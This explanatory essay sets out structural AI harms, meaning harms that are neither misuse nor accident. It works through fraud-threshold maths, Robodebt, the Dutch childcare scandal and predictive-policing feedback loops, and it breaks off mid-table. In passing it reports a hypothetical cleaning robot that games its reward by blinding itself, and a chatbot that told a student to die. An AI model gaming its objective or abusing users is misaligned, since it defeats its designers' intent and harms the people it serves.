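# AI Harms That Are Neither Misuse nor Accident

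## The misuse and accident categories, and the harms between them

Researchers and policymakers commonly divide the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, as when a fraudster clones someone's voice and phones that person's parents for money. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way its designers and operators do not intend, as when a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian and drives on. Some serious harms fit neither category. In these cases, the system does roughly what an organisation set it up to do and nobody there wants to hurt anyone, but people still lose money, liberty or work because the organisation gains by running the system that way or fears what its rivals will do if it stops.

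Writers on AI governance use the term "structural risk" for much of what falls between misuse and accident. It means risk that comes from the incentives and relations among people, organisations and systems, and that would largely remain if one of them behaved differently. The older categories of misuse and accident are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", meaning those that arise from widespread deployment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrates on the first two.

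### Where the two categories came from

Both terms were in use by 2016. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making group, planned to devote so much staff time to AI. It sorted the dangers into "misuse risks", "accident risks" and a short remainder called "other risks". The remainder covered changes caused by widespread use of AI without any particular accident or misuse, such as automation that leaves many people with worse jobs. Karnofsky gave these changes lower priority for three reasons: they would probably come gradually and leave time to respond, they were less likely to amount to a global catastrophe, and they were somewhat less neglected. The ranking was tentative, and a donor can reasonably give these risks lower priority without thinking them small. The first reason is the weakest, because gradual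 onset helps only if somebody is measuring the harm as it grows.

In June of that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave a fuller account of accidents. It described an accident as a case where a human designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system built for that task produces "harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process the fault lies, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its own vision, and one whose objective doesn't protect a vase may knock it over to clean faster. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff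 about every object. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, as when the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

In each of these stories, the designer would be dismayed by the result and want to fix it. That reaction is a large part of what the word "accident" conveys, but designers tend not to react this way to the harms that fall between misuse and accident.

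The matching work on misuse is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It defines malicious use loosely, as all practices that people intend to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Its scenarios are narrower, since somebody has to deploy AI, or break into an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. Brundage and colleagues leave out indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and "system-level threats" that come from the interaction of actors who are not malicious, such as groups that race each other to the bottom on AI safety, though they call these threats real, important and urgent.

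Neither founding text, then, covered the whole field. Amodei and colleagues likewise list misuse (which they call "abuse"), fairness and the economic consequences of machine learning as separate topics. The gap appeared when readers treated the two scopes together as complete.

### The objection from structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as a prevailing approach that misses a great deal. They argue that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Remedies then target that step too. Governments restrict access to dangerous tools and punish culprits, and engineers make systems more robust. But the chain is often much longer, and somebody could intervene earlier.

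Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation of the war's origins, railway schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, so largely defensive decisions, made under great uncertainty, added up to a general war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody needed to misuse them. They concede that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the railways need not have been decisive to show that a technology can contribute to a disaster without malfunction or abuse.

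The test behind the example is whether the risk would change if one agent were different. The danger of misuse drops if a malicious person loses the motive or access, and the danger of an accident drops if an engineer is more patient or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are describing situations where changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. In a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, Dafoe made the point again with the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for those effects, or to find a single agent who could have averted them by acting differently.

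The criticism that the accident literature looks only at the last step before a harm is a little unfair. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses causes that arise well before any crash, when a designer writes down the objective. But it does not examine why the designer, or the designer's employer, wanted that objective, and the criticism is fair on that point.

One of the two questions in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective is how AI changes the incentives people face. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. AI could help a rival process enough data to find missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A state that fears losing its forces then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive. AI may have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system took part in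 the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. They see the same mechanism in more ordinary settings, such as markets where AI favours the largest companies, or cheap data collection that erodes privacy.

The other question is how existing incentives shape the way people build and use AI. It applies even to events that look like accidents, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Engineers under pressure to impress had switched off the car's emergency brake. The question also applies to weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage. A military in that position may understand the risk of accidents and still accept it because of what a rival might do.

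### Two questions, four cells

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about properties that might make future AI systems dangerous in themselves, briefly defines accidents, misuse and structural harm. In an accident, the system causes harm because it is not working as intended. In misuse, the operator uses the system to harm somebody. In structural harm, the system works as intended and its operator doesn't want to hurt anyone, but the interaction between the system and its surroundings harms people. The paper's examples of structural harm include systems that perpetuate inequality or contribute to unemployment.

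Two questions are enough to separate these cases: did the system behave as specified, and did its operator seek the harm? A specification is what people ask a system to do, including its objective, data, rules and decision threshold. An email spam filter's specification includes the goal of catching junk, the old messages the filter learned from, a rule that lets known contacts through, and the score above which a message goes to the junk folder.

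| | Operator seeks the harm | Operator does not seek the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **System behaves as specified** | Misuse: a fraudster's cloned voice convinces the victim's parents | Structural harm: a system meets its targets while outsiders bear the cost |
| **System does not behave as specified** | Misuse gone astray: an attacker's drone hits the wrong target | Accident: a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian |

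Matteucci and colleagues have no separate name for the stray drone. They define misuse only by the operator's purpose, so the drone counts as misuse whether or not it works.

"As specified" is best read as meaning that the system does what the people who specified it meant it to do. The cleaning robot that blinds itself meets its written objective perfectly, but Amodei and colleagues rightly count it as an accident because no designer wanted a blind robot. One practical test is to show the operator what the system is doing. If the operator hurries to fix it, the harm was an accident. If the operator looks at the results, sees that the targets are met and carries on, the system is now running as specified, even if it wasn't at launch. On this reading, a harm can start as an accident and stop being one.

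It is also not always clear whether an operator seeks harm. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied the accident terminology to real cases and found that those who control a system sometimes set its priorities "in knowing direct opposition" to the well-being of people with less influence. Such operators know about the harm but do not want it for its own sake, and under the definitions above they do not seek it. This is part of why the machine-learning researcher David Krueger rejects the split between accident and misuse.

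The structural cell is also not quite the same as structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. It is wider because it includes harms that a change in one agent's behavior could end. For example, a welfare office's harmful scoring system belongs in the cell if it works as specified, even though the office could end that particular harm by switching the system off.

Writers also use "misuse" and "accident" broadly enough to cover nearly every harm. Brundage and colleagues mention algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it accidental. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) puts "Successful Optimization as the Source of Failure" in a chapter on accidental catastrophe. If an accident is any harm that nobody wanted, then by definition no harm falls between misuse and accident. This creates a practical problem, because a developer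 who hears "accident" looks for a fault to repair, and there may be none.

Incident records give only a rough idea of how much harm falls outside the two categories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of them, and failures and limitations of AI systems for 13%. The other 44% includes discrimination, privacy violations and false information, and many of these incidents are errors that nobody intended, so the whole share can't be counted as structural. The paper sorts incidents by the kind of harm, whereas the table sorts them by how the harm came about, so somebody would have to classify each case individually to place it in the table.

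### How a working system does harm

Four more ideas explain how a system can meet its specification and still hurt people.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and a school can raise them by drilling pupils on past papers. Raji and Dobbe describe a case at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million over five years on an advisory tool from IBM Watson. Privacy law prevented the tool from using patient records, so it drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Then a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Specialists revised their lung-cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the tool's predictions. Published literature is usually a reasonable proxy for clinical experience, which is why people adopt it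 and then forget that it is a proxy.

An institutional incentive is what an organisation or its staff gain or lose by a decision. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close will get short calls, and some customers will ring back with the same problem. Incentives help explain why a bad proxy can stay in use after everyone has noticed its flaws, when bonuses depend on it.

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the party deciding. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a car's brake fault, which can injure a pedestrian as well as the driver who chose the car. Buyers can avoid a careless manufacturer, but pedestrians don't have that influence over it, so companies will tend to spend too little on preventing injuries to them unless liability law or regulation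 makes the companies bear the cost. Raji and Dobbe see the effect of legal pressure in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private records. American law protects video records unusually well, and after subscribers sued, Netflix cancelled a follow-up contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been so willing to compromise without the legal threat, and they note that screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, has yet to change corporate decisions much.

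In a broader study, Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures of the listed companies involved. US securities law requires these companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. By the first regular filing after an incident, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and filings from Google's parent, Alphabet, covered that type of risk both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of risk before or after. The study did not measure costs, so some of the undisclosed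 harms may have cost the companies money that they failed to report. The more likely explanation, which Allmendinger and colleagues favour, is that harms spread across the public rarely give anyone a claim against the company.

A false positive occurs when a system flags something wrongly, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. A more sensitive alarm catches more fires but also causes more false alarms. In a home, the people who put up with the noise are also the ones the alarm protects, so they have good reason to choose a sensible setting. An organisation that sets a threshold for strangers keeps the benefit of each correct flag, while much of the harm from each wrong one falls on other people as an externality. The same or a similar arrangement recurs in three kinds of cases: agencies that score people for fraud, police forces that forecast where crime will happen, and platforms that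 rank content to hold attention.

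## Fraud scoring and who bears the cost of errors

An agency that scores benefit claims for fraud has to decide how suspicious a claim must look before staff act on it. The standard rule weighs two costs. One is the cost of flagging an honest claim, written cFP because the wrong flag is a false positive. The other is the cost of letting a fraudulent claim through, written cFN because a miss is a false negative. The agency should flag a claim when its probability of fraud is higher than

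cFP / (cFP + cFN).

If a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent, flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cFP. Letting it through is a mistake with probability *p*, for an expected cost of *p* × cFN. Flagging has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × cFP is smaller than *p* × cFN, and solving for *p* gives the threshold.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. The bank loses the whole amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% on a genuine one. Refusing an honest customer costs it $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the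 chance of fraud passes about 4%, even though nearly all customers at that level of risk are honest.

The bank presumably counts the $20 because an annoyed customer can switch banks. Someone who depends on a welfare benefit can claim it from only one agency, and the agency can leave that person's losses out of its calculations.

### Whose costs go into the formula

Suppose that wrongly flagging an honest claim costs a welfare agency 50 in staff time, and that missing a fraudulent one costs it 950. The agency minimizes its expected costs by flagging claims whose probability of fraud is above 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. Of the claims right at that threshold, 19 out of 20 are honest.

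If a wrong flag also costs the honest claimant 2,000 in late rent, borrowed money and days off work to find old documents, its full cost is 2,050, and the threshold becomes 2,050/(2,050 + 950), or about 68%. The model, the claimants and the amount of fraud are the same in both calculations.

When a claim has between a 5% and 68% chance of being fraudulent, flagging it benefits the agency but causes a net loss overall. Suppose 100 claims each have a 20% chance of being fraudulent. The agency flags them all, catches about 20 frauds and saves 19,000. It spends 4,000 on the 80 honest claims, for a net gain of 15,000, while the 80 honest claimants lose 160,000. Their losses don't appear in the agency's accounts, so a manager who looks only at those accounts will think the flagging went well.

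The higher threshold is open to reasonable objections. The figure of 2,000 is hard to estimate because it includes harms, such as a month of lost sleep, that the agency is never billed for. The 950 comes from taxpayers, who bear the cost of fraud. And an agency that acted only above 68% would approve many claims that are more likely fraudulent than not, which voters would dislike and fraudsters would eventually notice.

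A better response is often to make a wrong flag less harmful. If the agency keeps paying people while it checks their claims, the claimant's loss might fall from 2,000 to 100. The threshold is then 150/(150 + 950), or about 14%, and the agency can check many more claims without doing more harm than good. So the right threshold depends on what happens to people after they are flagged, which a test of the model's accuracy doesn't measure.

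An agency can also lower its own threshold. If it makes claimants do the checking and cuts its cost per wrong flag from 50 to 5, its threshold drops to about 0.5%. If it also keeps money that honest people pay by mistake, a wrong flag becomes profitable. If a review costs 50 and brings in 500 that the claimant never owed, cFP is −450 and the threshold is −450/500, or −90%. Every probability is above that, so flagging everyone minimizes the agency's costs.

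Elkan argues that in any reasonable set of costs, a wrong label should always cost more than a correct one. He notes that if labeling an honest case as fraud costs no more than labeling it honest, the best policy is to label every case as fraud. This is a sensible warning to programmers, but a government can create the same situation through ordinary bookkeeping, by counting all the money it recovers as savings without checking whether people owed it.

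### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Its software used a fairly simple rule to compare two sets of income records. It used no machine learning, and nobody calculated the probability that a given person owed money. The incentives around it, though, were close to those of an agency with a negative cFP.

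Australian law set a person's benefit by the income they actually received in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had long compared people's declarations with tax records, and it used the differences to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt replaced most of this with a process that the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and a law blog post quoting the official inquiry at length, barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describe in similar terms:

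1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that a person's employers had reported for a financial year.
2. Software compared that figure with the income the person had declared to the department.
3. If the two didn't match, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.
4. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
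5. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the department treated the reduction as an overpayment and demanded it back, with a possible penalty of 10%.

In a simplified example, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. These are not the real Australian rates.

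| Per fortnight | Working half (13 fortnights) | Benefit half (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the person received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim to assess | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

The person truthfully declared no income in the second half of the year and received the correct benefit. After averaging, they appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, A$800 above the limit, so the benefit should apparently have been A$400 lower. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty.

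The mistake is to use a yearly average as a proxy for fortnightly income, even though the A$26,000 and the division by 26 are both correct. If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have put all the income in the working half and found no debt, but employers only had to report the financial year. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Professor Whiteford, who examined the method for the official inquiry, argued in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works badly for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years don't line up. People with uneven incomes are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year.

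The online system also had many ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when an employer's name was written in two different ways. Engineers could repair those faults, but averaging would have produced the same false debts even on a website that worked perfectly.

### The promised savings and the burden of proof

The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. A mismatch between records doesn't show that anyone owes money, and the 20,000 or so files that staff had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of what there was to recover. But officials seem to have reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches must mean a great deal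 of money to recover, according to the inquiry's overview, which barnoldlaw quotes.

The savings also depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told its officers to send callers back to the website. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it used to review in a year.

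This could work only if somebody else did the checking, which fell to the people who received the letters. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Others never saw the letter because it went to an old address. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so anyone planning the full scheme could expect averaging to decide most cases.

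Replying was risky too. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. Many did so because the yearly figure was correct, but nobody warned them that the department would then average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Most people in the pilot didn't respond when the department asked them to correct the record, so their silence was very weak evidence of what they had earned. The scheme's defenders argued that overpayments happen, that public money is at stake, and that everyone had this chance to respond before the department used averaging. That would be a decent defence only if silence were good evidence of a debt.

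The new arrangement changed both terms of cFP. A wrong notice now took up almost no staff time at the department, because the recipient did the work instead. A debt that existed only because of averaging brought in as much money as a real one, unless the recipient got it overturned.

### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised that the legislation required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and the necessary changes.

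The version that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging. It falsely stated that the method for assessing income would stay the same and that no new legislation was necessary. Officials might have wanted to avoid a bill because Parliament would have had to change the rules for benefits that people had received and spent years before, and the opposition and the public would have objected.

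The harm became public within months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of debts that were plainly wrong, including some that people first heard about from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced errors. Whiteford also warned of the problem in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* recounts that he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

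Under the practical test for an accident, the operator had now seen what the system was doing. The department paused the online system in January 2017, made some repairs and kept averaging. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was allowed "as a last resort", though the opinion cited no statute or case. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the information available. For the next two years, ministers relied on that report whenever anyone challenged the scheme.

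Appeals did little to change the rule. Several people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, and its members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In terms of the threshold formula, each successful appeal cost the department only one debt, when a ruling that applied to everybody could have ended the scheme.

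The department seems to have understood this difference by 2019. A woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis in her case. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without defending the method. Social Services had received a draft opinion against averaging from Clayton Utz, a private law firm, in August 2018, but nobody finalized it or acted on it.

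In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady fortnightly income. The government settled another case, Amato, in which the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to show that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, five years after the first legal advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

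### What the inquiries found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide. It also estimated that the scheme saved about A$406 million but cost A$971 million to set up, run and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million, according to the transcript of *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, held on the day the inquiry's report was published in July 2023.

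Robodebt therefore failed even when judged only by the agency's own accounts. The incentive problem remains, because ministers and officials based their decisions on forecast savings that were included in the 2015 budget, while most of the bills arrived years later. The more useful of the inquiry's 57 recommendations deal with how such decisions are made. One would require departments to document the assumptions behind promised savings and give them to the finance department to test. Others would give ministers legal advice along with the proposal and let independent experts examine the rules of automated systems.

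The inquiry referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates misconduct by public officials. In March 2026 the commission published its findings that two of the public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The commission decides on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either case to prosecutors, because key admissions made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

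The finding that four people did not act corruptly leaves open whether they acted well. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison failed in his responsibility to make sure that the proposal was lawful and that Cabinet understood it, and a minister can fail in that way without being corrupt. The two adverse findings make it harder to describe Robodebt as a harm that came purely from incentives, because deception helps explain how averaging got past Social Services and the Ombudsman. But deception explains much less about why a method with a known legal problem was so attractive, or why the department carried on after newspapers had described the results.

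### How many people, and how much money

Sources disagree about the size of Robodebt. At the 2023 press conference, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. Shorten, the minister for government services, cited 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court and tens of thousands of others. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report that argued for a Royal Commission, gives A$1.73 billion and 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 were pursued for almost A$752 million.

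The Royal Commission's overview lists A$746 million in refunds to 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. Read literally, these figures add up to about A$2.5 billion, but the other sources give a total very close to A$1.75 billion, refunds included. The lower total looks more likely. Adding the class action settlements to it also gives roughly the "more than $2.4 billion" that SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports as the scheme's cost to the government.

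The government first settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and about A$112 million reached group members in 2022. Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered information that the court hadn't considered. The two sides then agreed to a new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. It adds A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered for a share, so the average payment would be about A$3,800.

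Most of that money is due about now. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that people would receive it before the end of 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October, gives a slower timetable. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and people who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that a separate dispute over the litigation funder's share had reached an appeals court by late August.

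### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt relied on income averaging, and most of its false debts would not have existed without it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to attribute to one piece of software. It involved a self-learning risk model that discriminated, but much of the financial damage came from rules that applied after the model had run.

The Dutch government reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Poorer families can get back up to 96%, and richer ones about a third. The tax authorities pay in advance and work out the exact entitlement later, so even an honest family can end up owing money. From 2011 the government treated suspected fraud increasingly harshly, and in 2013 the tax authorities introduced the "risk classification model".

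Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from documents by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary inquiry. The developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points. The model added up the points for every new application or renewal, so applications scored higher the more they resembled earlier incorrect ones. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score.

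One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". An applicant without Dutch citizenship received a higher risk score for that reason alone. The government replied to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This reply is weak because, although the model did not distinguish Ghanaians from Germans, it distinguished both from the Dutch and used that difference to select applicants for officials to examine.

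The Dutch authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected its application, so selection immediately cost the family money. In the worked example above, continuing payments during the check cut a claimant's loss from a wrong flag from 2,000 to 100.

If a parent had forgotten to sign the contract with the childcare provider, or had paid their own contribution late or not in full, the authorities could reclaim the entire childcare benefit and stop all future payments. The sums easily reached tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families had to repay more for the same mistake because the benefit covered a larger share of their costs. If childcare cost €15,000 a year, a family reimbursed at 96% would owe €14,400, while one reimbursed at a third would owe €5,000.

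The authorities also refused to let parents they had labelled fraudsters repay in instalments if the parents had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. A family with several children in day care could easily receive that much. In both cases, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. Amnesty International reports that they used the €3,000 limit simply to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Some parents lost their homes, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

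The authorities also had a financial reason to find fraud, because they had to show that their new detection methods, including the model, recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for themselves. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, and the threshold formula shows why. If a unit has to cover its costs from what it seizes, money from a parent who forgot a signature counts for as much as money from a criminal, and the unit gains nothing by finding that a parent was honest. Under the full-repayment rule, trivial errors could also be the most lucrative to find, because they were common and each brought in the entire benefit.

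### What the model caused

Comparing the model with random selection can separate its part in the harm from the rest. If the tax authorities had chosen applications for review at random, non-Dutch parents would not have faced a higher chance of selection because of their score. But the parents selected would still have lost their payments during the review, and a missing signature would still have cost them the whole benefit.

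Suppose the authorities had kept the model but reclaimed only money that a family should not have received, and had continued payments during the review. The model would still have discriminated, which is a serious wrong in itself, and officials would have sent foreign parents more letters and requests for documents. But far fewer families would have gone bankrupt.

On this comparison, the model mainly determined who came under suspicion, while law and policy mainly determined the consequences. A biased selection does more harm when being selected is ruinous, and Amnesty International notes that the harsh repayment rules fell most heavily on poorer families, who often also belonged to ethnic minorities.

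Civil servants also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched a database for all 6,047 applicants with that nationality and investigated them. In another case, officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". If staff had also looked harder at foreign applicants in earlier years, they would have found more errors among them, and a model trained on those files would have learned to treat foreigners as riskier. The documents don't establish how large that effect was.

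Amnesty International presents the model as a small but important part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. It also found that the tax authorities had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it. Amsterdam, by contrast, later piloted its own welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, before deciding whether to adopt it. A human rights assessment should have revealed the citizenship factor, but it might well have missed the repayment rules, because they were not part of the model.

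Four official advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the Dutch benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal reached the public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the families' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authorities had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those who could show greater losses. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least €30,000. About 70,000 children had also received compensation. By that autumn, the procedures had become so complicated that some parents faced a wait of years. The scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination by the model.

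## Predictive policing and data made by patrols

Police forecasting software, like the Dutch childcare model, learns from records that reflect officials' choices. Police then use its forecasts to help decide where to patrol, and what officers find there becomes data for later forecasts. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data used to produce later ones.

Some predictive policing systems mark small squares on a map where they predict crime is most likely during the next day or shift, and officers patrol those squares when they have time. Others score people on their risk of committing a violent crime or being the victim of one.

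The best-known system for places is PredPol, which its American maker renamed Geolitica in 2021. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t*:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the square's background rate. The sum includes every earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. A new crime immediately raises the expected rate by θω, and the increase then fades at speed ω, much as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. A burglary there today triples the rate to 0.03, and half the increase is gone in a week.

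PredPol's formula does not use race, and The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, reports that the company cited this as proof that its software avoids the civil rights violations seen with other systems. But the formula uses recorded crimes, and a crime is recorded only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. If two streets each have 100 drug offences a year, and police notice 10% of them on one street and 1% on the other, the record will show ten offences on the first street and one on the second. Police records therefore reflect where officers spend their time as well as where crime happens.

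### The loop as an urn

A mathematical model of the loop, published in 2018, treats the police record as an urn of coloured balls. In a city with two districts, North and South, it works like this:

1. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in North and a blue one for each in South.
2. Each day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends its patrol to the matching district.
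3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

Suppose the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The mixture eventually settles at a random split, with every split equally likely. There is a one in five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

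If patrols in North are even slightly more likely to find a crime, North's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 55% of days in North and 50% in South, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. Leaving chance aside, North gets 60% of patrols after about 2,700 days and 75% only after more than four million. The shift slows because old balls never leave the urn, so each new ball changes the proportions less.

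Real systems give old crimes less weight, which makes the loop much faster. Suppose the department makes 2,000 patrols a month and divides them in proportion to the crimes it discovered the month before. The chances of finding a crime are still 55% and 50%.

| Month | North's share of patrols | Crimes found in North | Crimes found in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 550 | 500 |
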